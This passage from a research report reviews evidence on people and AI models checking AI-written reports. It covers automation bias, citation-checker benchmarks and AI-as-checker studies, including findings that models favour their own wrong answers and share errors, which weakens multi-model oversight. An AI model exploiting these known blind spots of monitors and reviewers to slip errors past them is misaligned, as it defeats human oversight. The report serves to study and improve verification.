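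Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent of 1,592. These figures understate the effect of wrong advice because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

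Even these rates are probably too low. The totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so they seem to include rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to switch. Correcting for this probably wouldn't remove the difference between the groups. Cadets did better in practice, so they presumably began with more right answers and had more opportunities to be misled. It is less clear whether their training explains the difference, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

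Specialists can be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined a system in which two readers assess each mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. However, the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with an AI as first reader (80.8 per cent) than with two people (85.0 per cent).

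### How far advice experiments apply to reports

Participants in advice experiments know which answers to check, have to respond to every one, and usually have the evidence in front of them. Someone reviewing a thirty-page report has to choose which of several hundred statements to question, and can miss an error without deciding whether the statement is correct. The evidence for most of the statements is also somewhere else.

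In advice experiments, people typically err by deferring to the machine even after looking at the evidence, but people reviewing reports probably err more often by not looking. Deference should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as when a mammogram can plausibly support two ratings. A thorough search for "Hartwell and Osei" either finds the article or does not, and a reviewer who finds nothing is unlikely to keep the reference just because the draft sounds confident.

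The drop to 19.8 per cent therefore has little relevance to fabricated references. It is more relevant to questions of interpretation, such as whether Lindqvist's article supports the claim about falls, because someone who has already read the draft's interpretation may interpret the article the same way. However, advice experiments may overestimate how much attention people pay, because they make people respond to every item.

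No one in the experiments described here was asked to check a bibliography or a legal brief. The results on figures and clinical notes are a reasonable guide to similar passages in other reports, but they don't show how often people detect fabricated references.

### Expertise

Experience helped in the mammogram experiment, and the doctor who kept the invented splint was the least experienced of the six. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across 13 studies. Nine reported automation bias, and five of those had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

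The survey suggests that online workers have little reason to check carefully. Beck and colleagues tested whether money would help by offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no meaningful difference. However, the bonus was only 75 pence, and even a larger one would not give participants knowledge they lacked.

Professional status alone does not protect people either. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI wrongly labelled patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake when the treatment did nothing, and appeared to be no better than lay people in an earlier study. Because the disease was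 fictitious, the doctors had no clinical knowledge of it to check the AI's labels against.

Expertise seems to help when it gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt a statement. In the bed-alarm example, the ward manager has such a reason because she remembers the extra nurses, while a distinguished surgeon who had never visited those wards would have none.

### Effort and time

Beck and colleagues also tested what happens when objecting takes more work. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those with the extra task objected less often to both wrong and correct figures, so accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 68 per cent with the extra task and 66 per cent without it. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

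This matters for organisations that care more about missed errors than false alarms, because a reviewer who has to find a replacement for every reference she questions may let the doubtful ones pass. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the items and another correct them. In a small office, it may be enough for the reviewer to mark a passage as doubtful and send it back to whoever drafted it.

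The evidence on time is less clear. Across all participants in the emissions experiment, time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. People who take longer may be more careful, so this does not show that giving hurried reviewers more time would help. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that a machine's suggestion influences people more when they have little time to decide.

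The same caution applies to the time savings in the two medical drafting experiments. An editor who spends 32 seconds on a note may be working efficiently or skimming, and the time alone doesn't show which.

### When errors are rare

People searching an image for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. After a long run of images without a target, people expect not to find one and stop searching sooner. Readers of a report that is nearly all correct could miss errors for the same reason.

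This is a problem for interpreting the experiments, because most of them contain far more errors than a reviewer would normally meet.

| Task | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 1 invention and 6 omissions in 50 drafts |
| Chest scan reports | Half of the drafts |
| Emissions figures | 4 of the 7 scored figures |
| Mammogram ratings | 12 of the last 40 suggestions |
| Heart sounds | 20 of 40 answers |
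| Aircraft | About half of the rounds with advice |

If the prevalence effect carries over to text, reviewers of ordinary reports will catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate. The discharge notes contained only one invented detail, which is a realistically low number, and five of six doctors caught it. However, the detail was a splint that nobody had applied, which may be unusually easy to notice.

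A machine's good record can also directly increase people's reliance on it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it failed one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. These bids suggest that reviewers will rely more on drafting models as the models improve, but they aren't evidence of bias, because it is sensible to pay more for a better tool.

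A few early errors may not make people vigilant. Half the participants in the emissions experiment saw three wrong figures at the start, and they caught no more errors in the next seven tables than those who had seen three correct ones. Participants in the heart-sound trial saw many more failures, but their average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The formula for surviving errors treats h as fixed, but the prevalence effect implies that it rises as drafts improve. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in a report and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of them, so 3 survive. A better model makes 4 errors, but the reviewer, who now expects fewer, misses half, so 2 survive. The final report is still better, but its errors fall by only a third, while errors in the draft fall by 60 per cent.

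People concentrating on one task can miss a conspicuous error. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists failed to notice it. This effect is called inattentional blindness, and it can occur however common the targets are. A reviewer told only to check the references may similarly miss a percentage that is obviously wrong.

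### Sceptical reviewers, warnings and explanations

Some participants in the emissions experiment had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

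This offers limited support for scepticism. The experiment measured people's existing attitudes and did not try to change them. Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants' trust in AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions have not prevented automation bias.

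More specific information may work better. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Members of the public made no such distinction. A label marking which parts of a draft someone has already checked might therefore help a trained reviewer decide where to focus, though the experiment did not test such labels.

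Explanations have a mixed record. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or confusing explanations can encourage misplaced trust. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that prompt people to verify an answer independently. A reviewer can check a claim in a report by following a link to the exact passage that supports it, whereas the model's explanation of why the claim is sound is more text she has to take on trust.

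### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think about the evidence instead of just accepting a suggestion. Schlicker and colleagues cite two earlier papers in favour of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that it can reduce overreliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues (2025) reported a reduction when they used partial explanations.

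Schlicker and colleagues expected the same result. They randomly assigned half of their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer and let them revise afterwards. The others saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, 52 per cent of the final answers from participants who had judged first were correct, compared with 65 per cent from the others. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing system.

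The participants' loss of confidence may explain this result. Those who judged first became less sure of their initial answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants, who had heard that the system was 96 per cent accurate, took each disagreement as evidence against themselves.

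The trial does not overturn the earlier findings. Cognitive forcing covers several techniques, and a technique that works for one task may fail when people are unsure of their own judgement. The heart-sound participants rated their skill at listening to hearts as average, and nearly half reported no professional experience. All of Kahn and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before receiving advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. Nobody in that experiment saw the advice first, so the results cannot show whether committing helped.

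A reviewer's first judgement may hold up better when it rests on a fact she can point to. Before opening the draft, the ward manager could write down what changed on the wards during the trial. If her list includes two extra nurses and the draft doesn't mention them, she has no reason to doubt her own rota just because the draft reads well. The consultancy's director has nothing comparable to write down, so doing the same would probably not help him much.

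The discharge-note experiment comes closest to testing this, because the doctors wrote their own notes before they edited the drafts. Five of the six then removed the invented procedure, but no comparison group edited the drafts without writing first. Five of the six doctors also produced edited notes that resembled the model's drafts more than their own handwritten versions, so their accounts did not stay independent for long. Writing a complete note first would also use up all the time the draft was supposed to save, while a short list of the facts the report must contain would take much less.

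## Tests of tools that check whether cited sources exist

The experiments above did not measure how often people spot a fabricated reference, but several teams have measured how often software does. A program has to infer whether a source exists from incomplete databases and untidy bibliographies, so the check is harder than it sounds. Some tools catch nearly every fabricated reference, but many of these tools also flag a large share of the real ones.

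### From reference to verdict

A citation checker usually works in five steps, and both kinds of mistake can happen at each step. One example is bibtex-updater, a free tool that Kim and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark.

The checker first splits the bibliography into references, and each reference into authors, title, journal, year and identifier. PDF files make this difficult, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) lists extraction errors among the main limits of current tools. When Kim and colleagues converted one set of references for testing, a bug dropped the last author from some, and bibtex-updater then flagged real articles for incomplete author lists. If the software doesn't recognise a fabricated reference as a reference, no later step will look it up.

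Next, the checker looks up the DOI in the DOI registry to see whether it resolves. A publisher's website may block automated visitors, and a poorly designed tool will then report the DOI as invented. Many real works have no DOI, including just over half of the sound references in the benchmark, so a tool that treats a missing DOI as suspicious will raise false alarms. A chimeric reference with the DOI of a real article passes this step.

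The third step is to search several databases for the title and first author. Those used by bibtex-updater include Crossref, which holds publishers' records, and DBLP, which covers computer science. No database is complete, and some take weeks or months to add new preprints. In one run, 53.7 per cent of references had at least one lookup that never finished. Using proper access keys and searching more slowly cut this to 10.0 per cent. A tool that treats an unanswered query as an empty result will flag real works. A tool can also pass a fabricated reference if it accepts a similar real work as the match.

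The checker then compares the reference with the best record it found. bibtex-updater chooses that record by weighting title similarity at 70 per cent and overlap between the author lists at 30 per cent. A reference to a real work can fail the comparison because the journal's name is abbreviated, or because the article appeared online a year before it appeared in print. A looser comparison avoids these false alarms but may accept a false title that differs from a well-known paper's by one word, such as the benchmark's example, "Attention Is All You Want".

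Finally, the checker accepts the reference, flags it or abstains. In the main test, bibtex-updater abstained on 154 of 1,119 references. If the user treats those 154 as sound, the tool has a detection rate of 82.0 per cent and a false positive rate of 5.1 per cent. Treating them as suspect raises the rates to 98.7 and 14.0 per cent.

### A benchmark with 14 kinds of wrong reference

*HALLMARK* contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are sound and 1,490 are wrong. Nearly all the sound ones are papers from five major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers kept a paper only if they could find its title in at least two databases.

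The researchers sorted the wrong references into 14 types, in three tiers by how much work a person would need to detect them. The easiest tier needs one lookup or none, such as for an invented DOI or an author called John Doe. The middle tier requires comparing several fields, for example when a real title appears with another paper's authors. The hardest tier includes titles that are wrong by a word or two and realistic references to papers that don't exist. Three of the types are hypothetical, since the researchers found no documented cases.

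A program created most of the wrong references by altering real ones in known ways, so the alteration determined the label automatically. GPT-5.1 wrote others, and the researchers discarded about 12 per cent of its output because it too closely resembled real papers. They also wrote some by hand, designed to evade detection, and collected 108 from published papers.

An audit later found that 52 references labelled as hallucinated were real papers, and the researchers corrected the labels. They then asked three language models, without showing them the labels, whether these references were real. The majority vote was right on only a third of the 52, compared with 97.5 per cent of 80 real-world hallucinations. The models often made the same errors, so a vote among them would have repeated most of the original mistakes.

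The researchers tested a simple DOI check and twelve language models that judged each reference from their training alone. They also tested bibtex-updater, cascades that combine it with a language model, and language models allowed up to five database lookups per reference. The results below are for the 1,119 references in the main test.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
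| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Kim and colleagues ran these tests in May and September 2026, and newer models exist. The same model name did not guarantee the same results. With the same instructions and references, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 75.2 per cent in May to 90.6 per cent in September, and its false positive rate rose from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent. Results also depended on the wording of the instructions. On a sample of 150 references, shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58.0 to 21.2 per cent, but also cut its detection rate from 91.4 to 72.0 per cent. The models' ranking barely changed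 with the wording, so it is more reliable than the individual figures.

### Why lookups can raise false alarms

Database lookups raised GPT-5.1's detection rate by 13 percentage points but also made its false alarms more common. The increase in false alarms was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose false positive rate rose from 12.7 to 43.1 per cent when it could use bibtex-updater. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, although real papers are often missing from one database or another.

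Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by applying fixed rules to the same searches of three databases. Flagging a reference if any one database lacked it gave a false positive rate of 72.9 per cent. Flagging it only if all three lacked it reduced the false positive rate to 4.9 per cent, but also reduced the detection rate from 83.5 to 25.1 per cent. Many wrong references have a real title, which at least one database will contain. A good checker therefore needs to look for contradictions, such as a real title with the wrong authors, as well as missing records.

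Lookups produced a much lower rate of false alarms in a second set of 341 citations, which ChatGPT had written for literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the sound references in this set, compared with 47.0 per cent in the main test. The sound references in the second set were all journal articles, which the databases cover well.

In this set, bibtex-updater used alone found all 139 invented articles but only 3 of the 12 real articles cited with the wrong authors. It caught 99.0 per cent of the errors by GPT-3.5, the older of the two models behind ChatGPT, and 84.1 per cent of those by GPT-4, which invented fewer articles and made subtler mistakes. If this trend continues in later models, searching for titles alone will catch a smaller share of their errors.

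### Rare errors and recent papers

More than half of the references in the benchmark are wrong, so Kim and colleagues used the precision formula to estimate what share of the checkers' flags would be correct if only 2 per cent of references were wrong. About one in six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would point to a real error, and about one in ten of those from Claude Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. These were the best results among the independent tools. For GPT-5.1 alone, the figure would be one in 25.

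Gemini ranks first because it flags so few references, but it misses more than half of the errors. In the earlier example of 150 references with 3 fabricated, it would find on average 1.4 of the fabricated ones and raise about 7 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 would find 2.7 and raise about 23. A lawyer filing a brief would probably accept the extra false alarms to catch one more invented case, but a conference screening thousands of papers might not.

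Many language models also wrongly flag real papers that are newer than their training data. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. The false positive rate rose from 41.1 to 75.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 10.0 to 59.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to their earlier rates. They may be better at judging unfamiliar papers, or they may have seen these papers in training. The researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

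The problem was worst with biomedical papers dated 2026. Each of the eleven models tested on them flagged at least 94 per cent of the real ones, and the models gave the date as the reason for 89 per cent of these false alarms. An up-to-date report is likely to cite many such papers. Reminding a model that its knowledge has a cutoff did not reliably help. With the reminder, GPT-5.1 flagged none of the real papers from 2024 and 2025, but it declined to judge 94 per cent of the references in that set and 53 per cent of older ones.

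### Why the cascade does better

In the cascade, bibtex-updater decided 882 of the 1,119 references and passed only the 237 doubtful ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The language model therefore could not wrongly flag most of the real papers. Sonnet judged 151 of the 237 to be hallucinated and 2 to be sound, and left 84 undecided.

The 99.0 per cent detection rate counts those 84 "could not confirm" results as flags. The published totals imply that all 84 citations were wrong, so in this test "could not confirm" was as reliable a sign of a wrong citation as "fabricated". This would not be true of an ordinary bibliography, which may include theses, government reports and book chapters that the databases lack. The benchmark includes only papers that appear in at least two databases, which favours tools that rely on database searches.

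Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the cascade's result an upper bound. They also developed bibtex-updater and the list of error types together, so the test partly mirrors the tool's own steps. There is some evidence that the tool does more than reproduce the benchmark's labels, since it had accepted 40 of the 52 real papers mislabeled as hallucinated.

A test on 152 real biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023 gives a better idea of how the cascade performs outside its home field. On its own, bibtex-updater abstained on 71 per cent of them. With Sonnet as the second stage, the cascade gave a verdict on all of them and still caught 97.5 per cent of the wrong references in the set, but its false positive rate rose from 3.7 to 18.9 per cent. If 2 per cent of references were wrong, about one in ten of its flags would be correct, down from one in three. That is roughly the same precision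 as Claude Opus 4.7 had in the main test. The design still looks sensible, but its advantage depends heavily on how well the first stage covers the field.

### When a wrong detail counts as fabrication

In four of the 14 types, the reference describes a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out some of the authors. These four types make up about a quarter of the wrong references. A copy editor would want a tool to flag them, but someone looking for invented sources might regard those flags as false accusations. Conferences that screen submissions differ on which errors they count as fabrication.

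Kim and colleagues rescored 20 versions of the checkers under different definitions. When they counted flags on those four types as false accusations, 16 of the 20 changed rank and bibtex-updater overtook the cascade. When they left those types out, the cascade kept its lead. An organisation should therefore decide which errors it wants to catch before comparing tools.

### Other tests of citation checkers

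*CiteAudit* applies its strict definition but allows some differences in how people write authors' names and accepts that preprints may later appear in journals. It contains 9,442 references in two sets. The first has 3,586 clean records of real works and 2,500 fakes that the researchers made by altering such records. The second has 2,889 correct and 467 wrong references, all collected from real manuscripts and scholarly records. The researchers tested general language models, a commercial checker from GPTZero and their own system.

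| Checker | Detection, artificial fakes | False positives, clean records | Detection, real errors | False positives, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| The researchers' system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the clean records but nearly half of the correct references from real manuscripts. False positive rates differed so much between the two sets that a test on clean records is a poor guide to how many false alarms a tool will raise in use. The artificial fakes may still resemble real errors, and *CiteAudit* cites GPTZero's identical detection rates on the two sets as evidence that they do.

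The researchers' own system did best overall in both sets. Like the *HALLMARK* cascade, it tries quick checks first and consults publishers' records and Google Scholar only for references that a web search doesn't settle. Its results also have the same main weakness as the cascade's, because the same people built the system and the test.

Badalova and Mayr tested five freely available checkers, none of them their own, on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They also checked the references by hand and found problems in 33. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed one of the five checkers, described in *HalluCiteChecker*, to run offline on an ordinary laptop in seconds.

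| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

These results are much worse than the cascade's. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as problem ones, so its flags did not help identify problem references in this test. Its developer designed it for papers in the format of one computational linguistics conference, which may partly explain the result. If 2 per cent of references had problems, only about one in 23 flags from even the most precise of the five tools would be correct.

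The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. The definition of a problem was also broad enough to include details such as a wrong publication status. Still, this test is the closest of these to ordinary use, because the tools processed real documents and the tools' developers did not choose the references. Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for a first screening and that a person should check every flag against the source's details.

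### Citation checkers for lawyers

Companies now sell similar tools for checking the court cases cited in legal briefs. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's buyer's guide for lawyers, describes seven of them. LawDroid CiteCheck AI extracts the citations from a document, looks them up in public databases such as CourtListener, and marks valid and invalid cases in different colours. CiteSentinel checks only whether the cited cases are valid, and costs from $19.99 per document. CaseRead screens pasted text for invented cases and is currently free.

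Other products also check how a source is used. BriefCatch RealityCheck combines database lookups with AI analysis to look for misquotations and misstated holdings (the legal points a court decided). Benchly's Beyond Assure uses fixed rules and scores how well a cited case fits the text around it.

Black gives no accuracy figures for any of these products and advises firms to find out how accurate a tool is and which case-law databases it uses. The three independent or academic comparisons described above tested scientific references, so they don't show how accurately tools check legal citations, which have a different format and are listed in databases with different gaps.

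A law firm can run its own small test by taking an old brief whose citations a lawyer has already confirmed, adding a few errors, and counting how many errors the tool catches and how many correct citations it flags. The errors should include invented cases and real case names with the wrong volume or page number. The correct citations should include some very recent decisions, which a database may not yet contain.

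### Real sources that do not support the claim

The bed-alarm report cites Lindqvist for its claim about falls. That citation would pass all five steps because the article exists, but the article does not support the claim. *HALLMARK* leaves out errors of this kind because detecting them requires the full text of the source.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a small pilot study on checking student dissertations with ordinary chatbots, recommends automating the checks on identifiers, titles and authors. It recommends only spot checks of the claims themselves, because current tools are unreliable when the reference is genuine. The same caution applies to legal products that look for misstated holdings.

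## Tests of AI models that check what other models claim

A language model can read Lindqvist's article in seconds and judge whether it supports the claim about falls. In recent tests, models used this way approved most sound claims but also accepted many wrong ones, and different models often made the same mistakes.

### How a claim checker works

The checker first splits the report into separate claims. "Bed alarms cut falls by a third on surgical wards" contains at least three, because a source may confirm that falls dropped without confirming the amount or the type of ward. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, uses a model to extract every verifiable claim. If the model misses a claim, no later step will check it.

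Next, the checker gathers evidence, usually the cited source and sometimes other documents from the web. This material limits how accurate its verdict can be. In one case from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an assistant searched an archive and answered that it held exactly 20 documents from 1920, when 4,772 matched. Three AI checkers rejected the answer when the search results included a notice that only the first 20 were listed. Without such a clear notice, a checker has little reason to object.

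The model then compares each claim with the evidence. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, has its model choose between "supported", "partial", "contradicted" and "insufficient material". The model may not rely on memory or treat a failure to obtain the source as a contradiction. It gives one verdict on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether the evidence as a whole does. The Lindqvist citation could fail the first test but pass the second if another article showed that alarms prevent falls.

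Raters for *NewsBench* mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. Under that rule, they would not mark the claim about falls false because of Lindqvist's article, which is about how quickly nurses reached the bed and does not contradict the claim. A checker that looks for unsupported claims needs a stricter rule and will raise more false alarms.

Finally, the checker either flags doubtful claims for a person to review or rewrites them itself. Rewriting saves time, but if the checker misjudges a correct passage, it can introduce an error.

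The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. The evidence therefore comes from tests of single steps and from tasks that resemble claim checking to varying degrees.

### Tracing figures to their sources

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. People labelled 211 claims according to whether the number could be traced to its stated source. A language model given the same evidence approved 95 per cent of the traceable claims. It flagged 34 of the 53 untraceable claims and accepted the other 19, all of which credited a number to the wrong source.

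The detection rate is 64 per cent and the false positive rate is about 5 per cent. If 2 per cent of a report's figures had the wrong source, about one flag in five would be correct. This compares well with most of the citation checkers, but more than a third of the errors would go undetected.

The researchers also built a strict rule-based program, which could certify only 23 per cent of the claims in the papers. When the program and the model both accepted a claim, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. The paper recommends letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

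### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether a model could help people find errors. They trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code, describe them, and then rate several critiques of it. Training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind of critique that the programmers rated highly.

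CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems more often than people did.

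Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided reviewers, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced alone. They often deleted its comments and less frequently added their own, so they mostly improved precision and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them without code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Second reviewers who read CriticGPT's critiques decided that the answer deserved a much lower rating in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for second reviewers who saw no critiques. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 per cent appears to cover only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the critiques may have swayed the reviewers. Still, the result suggests that a second review finds more problems when software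 chooses which answers to recheck.

By 2026, coding assistants included tools that let one model review another's work (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). Reports are harder to review than code in one respect, because nobody can run a report to see whether it works.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Three studies seem to disagree about how often models share errors, largely because they measured different things.

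| Study | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) | Multiple-choice questions | How often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer | 60% and 42% on two sets of questions |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | Judging answers about medical images | Odds of accepting one's own wrong answer, relative to another model's | 2.32 to 8.53 times as high |
| Peng and colleagues (2026) | Judging whether a text meets a stated requirement | Overlap between the items that leading models misjudge | 16.1% for reports, 20.6% for coding |

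*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to one set of questions and 349 models to another. If wrong answers were random, two models that both got a question wrong would give the same answer 33 per cent of the time on the first set and 13 per cent on the second. The actual figures were 60 and 42 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The researchers then used some models' answers to mark the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake.

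In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small vision models questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others. For example, a model that accepted 60 per cent of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78 per cent of its own at the reported odds ratio of 2.32, and about 93 per cent at 8.53.

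The models seem to have misread the image the same way twice. When they answered a question again without seeing their wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79 per cent of cases. They were also poor checkers in general, accepting 71 per cent of their own wrong answers and giving the wrong verdict about half the time. The direction of the result is more useful than its size, because larger models may do better.

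Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested stronger models on a task closer to report checking. Each model read an AI-written research report, or the record of a coding task, and decided whether it met one requirement. On reports, the best model scored 94.7 per cent, the average of its accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. Human annotators scored about the same. The overlap figures come from three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

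The models share many more errors than chance would produce, even though the overlap is only 16.1 per cent. Suppose two models each misjudge 10 claims out of 100, and 3 of these are the same. Together they misjudge 17 different claims, so the overlap is 3/17, or 18 per cent. By chance alone, they would share about one error, an overlap of about 5 per cent. If Peng and colleagues calculated overlap in this usual way, their models' scores imply that chance would give about 4 per cent for reports, a quarter of what they found.

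The result also doesn't conflict with that of Kim, Garg and colleagues, who measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. With a yes-or-no verdict, two wrong models always agree, so this measure would be 100 per cent for any pair. Peng and colleagues did not test whether a model judges its own writing more leniently, which was the main concern of Jin and colleagues. The studies suggest that a strong model from another developer will catch many of the first model's errors, though not as many as two independent checkers would.

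### More votes, little more information

Adding further models brings much less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers read pairs of short texts. In two of the three datasets, they had to decide whether the first text supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is the core of claim checking. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

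effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

The errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, and together the judges count as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine judges therefore count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

On that dataset, the panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On the other two datasets, the best model was more accurate than the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong in about one case in eleven. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for plain factual claims.

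Different kinds of software can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models and found that both tended to fail on the same items, so combining them in a cascade gained little.

### Using a second developer's model

Song compared having a model review its own work with having other models review it, a choice that organisations face. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song inserted 150 errors into them. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the work in fresh sessions.

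One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by Claude. This supports using another developer's model, but the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The weakest model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. A cheap second model may therefore add very little, whichever developer made it.

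Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. The study is small, and its records are imperfect. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because there was no way to confirm they were unedited model output.

Peng and colleagues found that models also differ in strictness when checking reports. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to accept partial reasoning or a near match, while Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter about facts and format. An organisation that pairs a strict checker with a lenient one has to decide what to do when they disagree. Sending every disagreement to a person is safest but can create a lot of work.

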